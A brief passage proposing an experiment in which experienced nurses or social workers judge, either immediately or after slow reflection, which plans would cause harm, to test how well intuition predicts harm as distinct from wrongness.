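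Researchers could also test quick judgements by asking some experienced nurses or social workers to say immediately which of several plans would hurt someone, asking others to work it out slowly, and then checking who was right. This would test how well intuition predicts harm, though not whether the harm would be wrong.
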